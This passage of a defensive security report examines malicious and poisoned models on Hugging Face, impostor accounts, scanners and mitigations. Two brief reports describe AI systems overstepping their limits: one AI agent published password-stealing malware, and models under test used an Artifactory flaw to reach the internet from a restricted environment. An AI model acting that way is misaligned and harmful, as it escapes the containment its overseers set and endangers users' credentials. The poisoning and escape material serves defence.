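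The fake Privacy Filter is much more clearly criminal, because a researcher has no good reason to collect strangers' passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. HiddenLayer found that another account had uploaded six more repositories with nearly identical code on 24 April 2026. It also found shared infrastructure that possibly linked the campaign to a malicious package on npm. If that link is right, people who attack software packages have started putting malware in model repositories too, much as Wood expected.

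He was less accurate about their method, at least in this case. In March 2024 he predicted that truly malicious people would take over existing accounts and replace popular models, as they had done with npm packages. The Privacy Filter attacker instead made a copy under a new name.

Criminals have also attacked machine learning systems without using a model file. JFrog cited research by the security company Oligo on Ray, software for running machine learning jobs across many computers. Ray accepted jobs without a password, and attackers had exploited thousands of Ray servers that their owners had left open to the internet. These attacks support Wood's view that machine learning systems attract attackers, but banning outside models would not have prevented them.

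None of these cases documents a criminal following Wood's whole route, from a public repository through a malicious model file to a named company's private data. The ByteDance intern came closest in one respect, because his malicious models damaged real work, but he was already inside the company and didn't need Hugging Face to get them in.

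## The defences Wood and Walker proposed, and how they have fared

By March 2024, security companies were regularly publishing posts about malicious models they had found on Hugging Face. Wood welcomed the posts but argued in *Practicalities of Malicious Models* that they stopped too early, because making a malicious model is only the attacker's first step. He expected people to keep finding such files on the site "probably forever", whatever Hugging Face did, because models in some formats are programs. He supported scanning and safetensors, but he also wanted Hugging Face to change the features that put a stranger's file in front of a company's engineers.

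Later evidence mostly supports this. If the November 2026 scan of Hugging Face found every malicious model on the site, an engineer who picked a model at random would have had about a 1 in 650,000 chance of getting one. Engineers don't pick at random, though, and attackers use names, popularity and invitations to improve their odds.

### Invitations and company names

Wood's top priority was preventing organization confusion. He proposed that invitation emails come from the address of the user who sent them, not from Hugging Face. An unfamiliar Gmail address might then make an employee suspicious. This change wouldn't help when employees find the fake account and ask to join, as they did in Wood's operation. Hugging Face's *Managing organizations* explains how to send invitations in bulk and approve requests to join, but not whose address the recipient sees, so it is unclear whether Hugging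 Face has made the change.

He also suggested requiring anyone who registers a company's name to have a working email address at its domain, such as dropbox.com for "dropbox". This is the stronger proposal because it would stop outsiders from taking the exact name, regardless of how employees found the account. But it would be awkward to run, because Hugging Face would have to decide which names belong to companies, which of two firms with the same name has the better claim, and what to do about research groups that have no domain.

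Hugging Face has adopted an optional version. An administrator can attach an email domain to an organization only if one of the administrator's own addresses matches it, according to settings text quoted in the forum thread *Access control for organization with verified name*. According to Hugging Face's *Advanced Security*, the verified badge depends on a setting in the company's paid plans. An outsider would therefore struggle to get a badge for Dropbox but can apparently still register an unclaimed company name without one.

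A newer control lets companies on Hugging Face's most expensive plan, Enterprise Plus, stop their users from joining other organizations, according to the site's *Team & Enterprise plans*. This would block organization confusion for the accounts a company manages. But a company that has never claimed its name on the site, like the ones Wood impersonated, won't have this control.

### Linked accounts

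Wood admitted that he and his peers "typically get lazy" and don't keep their fake organizations and email addresses separate. He suggested that Hugging Face look for several accounts used in the same session, a common way to catch abuse on other sites. Finding one fake organization could then expose the rest, though the method works best against careless attackers.

Hugging Face's public security documentation doesn't describe such a system, understandably, since the details would help attackers. A case from November 2026 suggests repeat offenders can still get back in, at least briefly. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes JFrog's discovery of an AI agent that had published a model designed to steal passwords and access keys. Five hours later, the same account returned under a new name with another malicious model, which drew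 no warning. Hugging Face disabled the campaign's 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no evidence of a real victim.

### Lookalike names

Wood also wanted Hugging Face to compare new names with popular ones, an idea that PyPI's operators had explored. One common measure is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of characters that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one name into another. Replacing the letter l in "google" with the number 1 gives "goog1e", so the distance is 1. A site could hold any new name within a distance of 1 or 2 of a popular publisher's name until a person had checked it.

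Such a check will also flag honest names. The names of two well-known language models, Google's BERT and Facebook's BART, are one change apart. Short names cause the most trouble, because any two four-letter names are at most four changes apart. In the 2025 university study of lookalike names, roughly nine in ten of the possible squats showed nothing suspicious or harmful, so blocking them all would mostly have affected honest publishers.

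A strict version of this check would have flagged one account related to the fake Privacy Filter campaign but missed the main one. SkillSafe's *Open-OSS/privacy-filter* describes the related account, "anthfu", whose name differs by one letter from that of a well-known developer, antfu. The main account, Open-OSS, was imitating OpenAI, but "open-oss" is four changes away from "openai". A cutoff loose enough to catch it would also flag every pair of four-letter names.

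The check also can't stop organization confusion, because the site has no genuine account to compare the name with. Hugging Face's security documentation covers scanning, logins and signing but doesn't mention a check on names. If the site had such a check in spring 2026, it didn't keep Open-OSS off the top of the trending list. Wood also suggested a typeface that makes l and 1 easier to tell apart, which would at least raise no false alarms.

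### Two-factor login

Wood expected account takeovers, so he wanted Hugging Face to require two-factor login for models above a certain level of use. Two-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from an app, as well as a password.

He took the idea from npm, which first required two-factor login for the accounts where a theft would do the most damage. According to GitHub's *Enhanced 2FA experience for your npm account* (2022), npm enrolled the maintainers of its top 100 packages on 1 February 2022 and planned to add those of the top 500 on 31 May. The next group was the maintainers of packages with a million weekly downloads or 500 dependent packages, according to Nesbitt's *Two factor authentication across package registries* (2026). PyPI has required two-factor login for every account since January 2024.

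Hugging Face hasn't gone as far. Its *Two-Factor Authentication (2FA)* presents 2FA as optional, although organizations on paid plans can require it of their members. Hugging Face's *Changelog* shows that users can now also sign in with a passkey, such as a fingerprint or security key, but this is optional too. The owner of a very popular model can apparently still protect it with only a password.

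Two-factor login stops a thief who has only a stolen password, but not an impostor who logs in to his own account, as both Wood and the Privacy Filter attacker seem to have done. It also may not stop someone who steals an access token, a stored credential that lets a program publish without a person logging in. In August 2026, Nesbitt found that npm was still closing off ways for tokens to bypass its two-factor rules.

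Hugging Face made progress on tokens in June 2026 by introducing a form of trusted publishing, which npm and PyPI already offered. A company registers the automated system that publishes its models, and that system gets a short-lived credential each time it runs, so there is no permanent token to steal. Wood recommended this kind of borrowing from package sites, but publishers have to choose to use trusted publishing.

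### Walker's detection tool

Walker's tool, bhakti, which came out around the time of the Black Hat Asia talk, looks for Lambda layers in Keras models. An investigator can run it on a model on her own computer or on Hugging Face. If it finds a Lambda layer, it tries to extract the code for her to read.

Dropbox also supplied rules that other security software can use to identify risky files. One flags every Keras model with a Lambda layer. Two narrower rules flag a model only if the layer uses a library for contacting websites or starting other programs. The last component runs on Amazon's cloud and checks models as people upload them to Hugging Face.

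The broad rule will flag some harmless models, but the narrow rules will miss malicious code they weren't written to detect. The broad rule is probably practical for a company, because a company loads far fewer models than Hugging Face hosts and, if Wood is right, Lambda layers should be rare in published models. An investigator could read the code in each flagged model.

bhakti doesn't cover pickle files, TensorFlow's built-in operations or poisoned weights. Its accuracy is also unclear. Wood told ITSPmagazine that he and Walker had "pretty excellent data" on the tool's results, but Dropbox's notes on it give no detection rate or false alarm rate. Walker hoped that other people would improve the code and write more rules. Dropbox last changed it on 15 April 2024, three days before the talk, and by June 2025 the project's page listed no copies made for further development.

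### Scanning on Hugging Face

Hugging Face and several security companies now do much more of this work. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* says the site scans every file each time someone changes a repository. It uses ClamAV, a free antivirus program that Cisco has extended to detect malicious code in common model formats. Hugging Face also worked with Microsoft to build a scanner for pickle files, and it shows results from Protect AI's and JFrog's scanners. Protect AI's scanner covers Keras as well as pickle, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, so the site now checks the type of model Walker studied.

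If a scan flags a file, Hugging Face shows a warning on the model's page and advises the owner to remove the file. An engineer looking at the page can see the warning, but a pipeline that downloads the model by name won't detect it unless the company has set the pipeline up to check scan results.

Scanners also have to separate malicious code from ordinary code. Hugging Face acknowledges that code inside a model isn't always malicious, so JFrog's scanner analyses what the code might do. JFrog has complained that Hugging Face's earlier scanners raised too many false alarms. JFrog was promoting its own product, but the complaint is plausible given how rare malicious models seem to be. If a scanner flagged one in 1,000 harmless models, it would raise about 3,270 false alarms across the site's public models.

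Scanners can also give different results for the same model. JFrog tells customers in *Detecting Malicious AI Models* that Hugging Face may label a model dangerous when JFrog's product doesn't, and the other way round. A company that relies on scanning has to decide in advance whether a warning from one scanner is enough to block a model.

Scanning misses some malicious models. In 2025 ReversingLabs reported that malicious models had escaped Hugging Face's scanning, a case it called nullifAI. The five malicious models from the November 2026 scan also escaped it. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reported that antivirus programs and pickle scanners flagged none of the live files when the researcher tested them. The researcher then released a free scanner that checks for both tricks. Such updates are useful, but they often come after people have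 downloaded the files, so a clean scan shouldn't be a company's only reason to trust a model.

### Names, downloads and isolation

Some of Wood's advice doesn't depend on Hugging Face. The quickest step is for a company to check who owns its name on the site and register it if nobody does. Many firms already buy web domains that resemble their own to keep impostors away, and Wood told ITSPmagazine that they should treat model repositories the same way. Registering the name protects that exact name, though not every variation. Companies should also keep names they no longer use, since Unit 42 showed that a stranger can register an abandoned one.

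Wood also wanted companies to know where their engineers get models, and pointed to the internal stores that many already use for packages. The products that provide these stores have improved since he found them lacking in 2023. In *Hugging Face on JFrog Artifactory*, Boudier explains how a company can bring in Hugging Face models through Artifactory. Cloudsmith, which sells a similar product, offers sample rules in *Extend EPM policies to Hugging Face artifacts* that admit only models from approved publishers or quarantine models that Hugging Face's scanners have flagged.

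A list of approved publishers would have kept out Open-OSS unless someone had added it by mistake. It wouldn't stop a malicious update from an approved publisher's stolen account. The internal store can also have flaws. Fortune (2026) reported that AI models OpenAI was testing had used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet from a restricted environment. JFrog has since fixed it.

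Isolation limits the damage when a malicious model gets through these checks. Wood told Dark Reading that companies should look at their sandboxing, and in 5stars217's *On Malicious Models* (2023) he warned that TensorFlow doesn't provide sandboxing. TensorFlow may read and write files, use the network and start other programs as part of its normal work, so a company has to impose limits from outside TensorFlow.

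The engineer who wants a model for reading contracts could first test it on invented contracts, on a machine with no internet access and no passwords. Malicious code would find little to steal there and have no way to send it out. Isolation gets harder when she starts training the model on real contracts, because the training job needs access to them and somewhere to save its result. The company can still restrict the job to one set of documents and one place to save, which would stop an intruder from altering the other models in the registry. But isolation can't stop a poisoned model from giving bad answers.

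### Pinning and signing

Pinning means asking for one exact version of a model instead of whatever is currently published under its name. The version can be identified by a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file's contents. In practice, changing even one weight always changes the hash. Pinning would protect a pipeline against the abandoned names that Unit 42 studied, because a stranger's replacement model wouldn't match the hash. It doesn't help if the pinned version was already malicious, and the company has to review and approve each update itself.

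Signing instead helps users identify who published a file. The publisher creates a digital signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file came from the key's owner and hasn't changed since. An attacker can sign malware too, so a company still has to decide whose signatures to trust.

Hugging Face lets publishers sign their changes and shows a "Verified" label on those that pass (Hugging Face, *2024 Security Feature Highlights*, 2024), but signing is optional. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing whole models. Signing protects only companies that refuse unsigned models, and they can refuse them only if the publishers they rely on sign their work.

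### The AI bill of materials

An AI bill of materials records a model's origin, data, components and versions. Wood told ITSPmagazine that a company needs this history to detect poisoning. The history should show where the model came from, how it reached the company and whether every version went through the same experiments.

Suppose the contract model's entries in the registry look like this:

| Version | Start of hash | Recorded experiment | Test accuracy |
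|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81c4 | No. 38 | 92% |
| 6 | 3f9a | No. 41 | 94% |
| 7 | b207 | None | None |

The new hash shows that the file changed between versions 6 and 7. The company's normal process would have recorded an experiment and a test, so somebody probably changed the model another way. Wood gave a new hash with no recorded experiment or test as an example of what security teams should look for. It could reveal an edit like his change to Australia's capital even if nobody asked the model about Australia.

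A mismatched hash can have an innocent explanation, such as an engineer converting the model to safetensors, which changes the hash but not what the model has learned. The check can also miss tampering that happens during a recorded training job, or before the model reaches the company. If the same login can alter both the registry and the experiment records, an intruder could change both, so the company should keep them under separate control.

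Wood thought many companies already had some of the records they needed. A firm that trains models on European customers' data may have to remove one person's information and retrain, so it should already know which data went into which model. The security team could use the same records. But he called the AI bill of materials "very new" in 2024 and noted that most organizations hadn't mastered the ordinary software version. CycloneDX and SPDX, two widely used formats for software bills of materials, had both added ways to describe models and datasets by the time he spoke or soon after, so the lack of a standard format is no longer the main obstacle. Companies still have to collect the information and check it when a model changes.

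### Code outside the model file

Even a perfect check of the model file would miss flaws in the software that loads it. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reported three such flaws in a Hugging Face library. They bypassed the library's safeguard against running a publisher's own code, which let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it.

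These libraries also depend on many other packages. In *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz counted 305 direct and indirect dependencies for transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running many kinds of model. The popular package requests, which programs use to contact websites, had 14. That gives an attacker about 20 times as many packages to target. Most of them are presumably harmless, and the counts seem to include packages needed only for developing the libraries, so an ordinary user may install fewer.

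The researchers also showed how a single bad dependency can compromise a model. Python packages running in the same program can read and change each other's variables. In a harmless demonstration, a package changed the value of pi in PyTorch to 3. An attacker could similarly weaken a running model's defences without changing its saved file, so the file's hash and signature would still match and a scan of the model would find nothing.

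To catch this, a company has to apply its ordinary software controls to the machine learning pipeline, including pinned packages and a bill of materials that lists them. Gao and colleagues found little sign that machine learning developers were paying more attention to security because of the added risk. They compared security discussions in the 50 most popular machine learning projects on GitHub with those in 50 popular projects of other kinds and found similar awareness.
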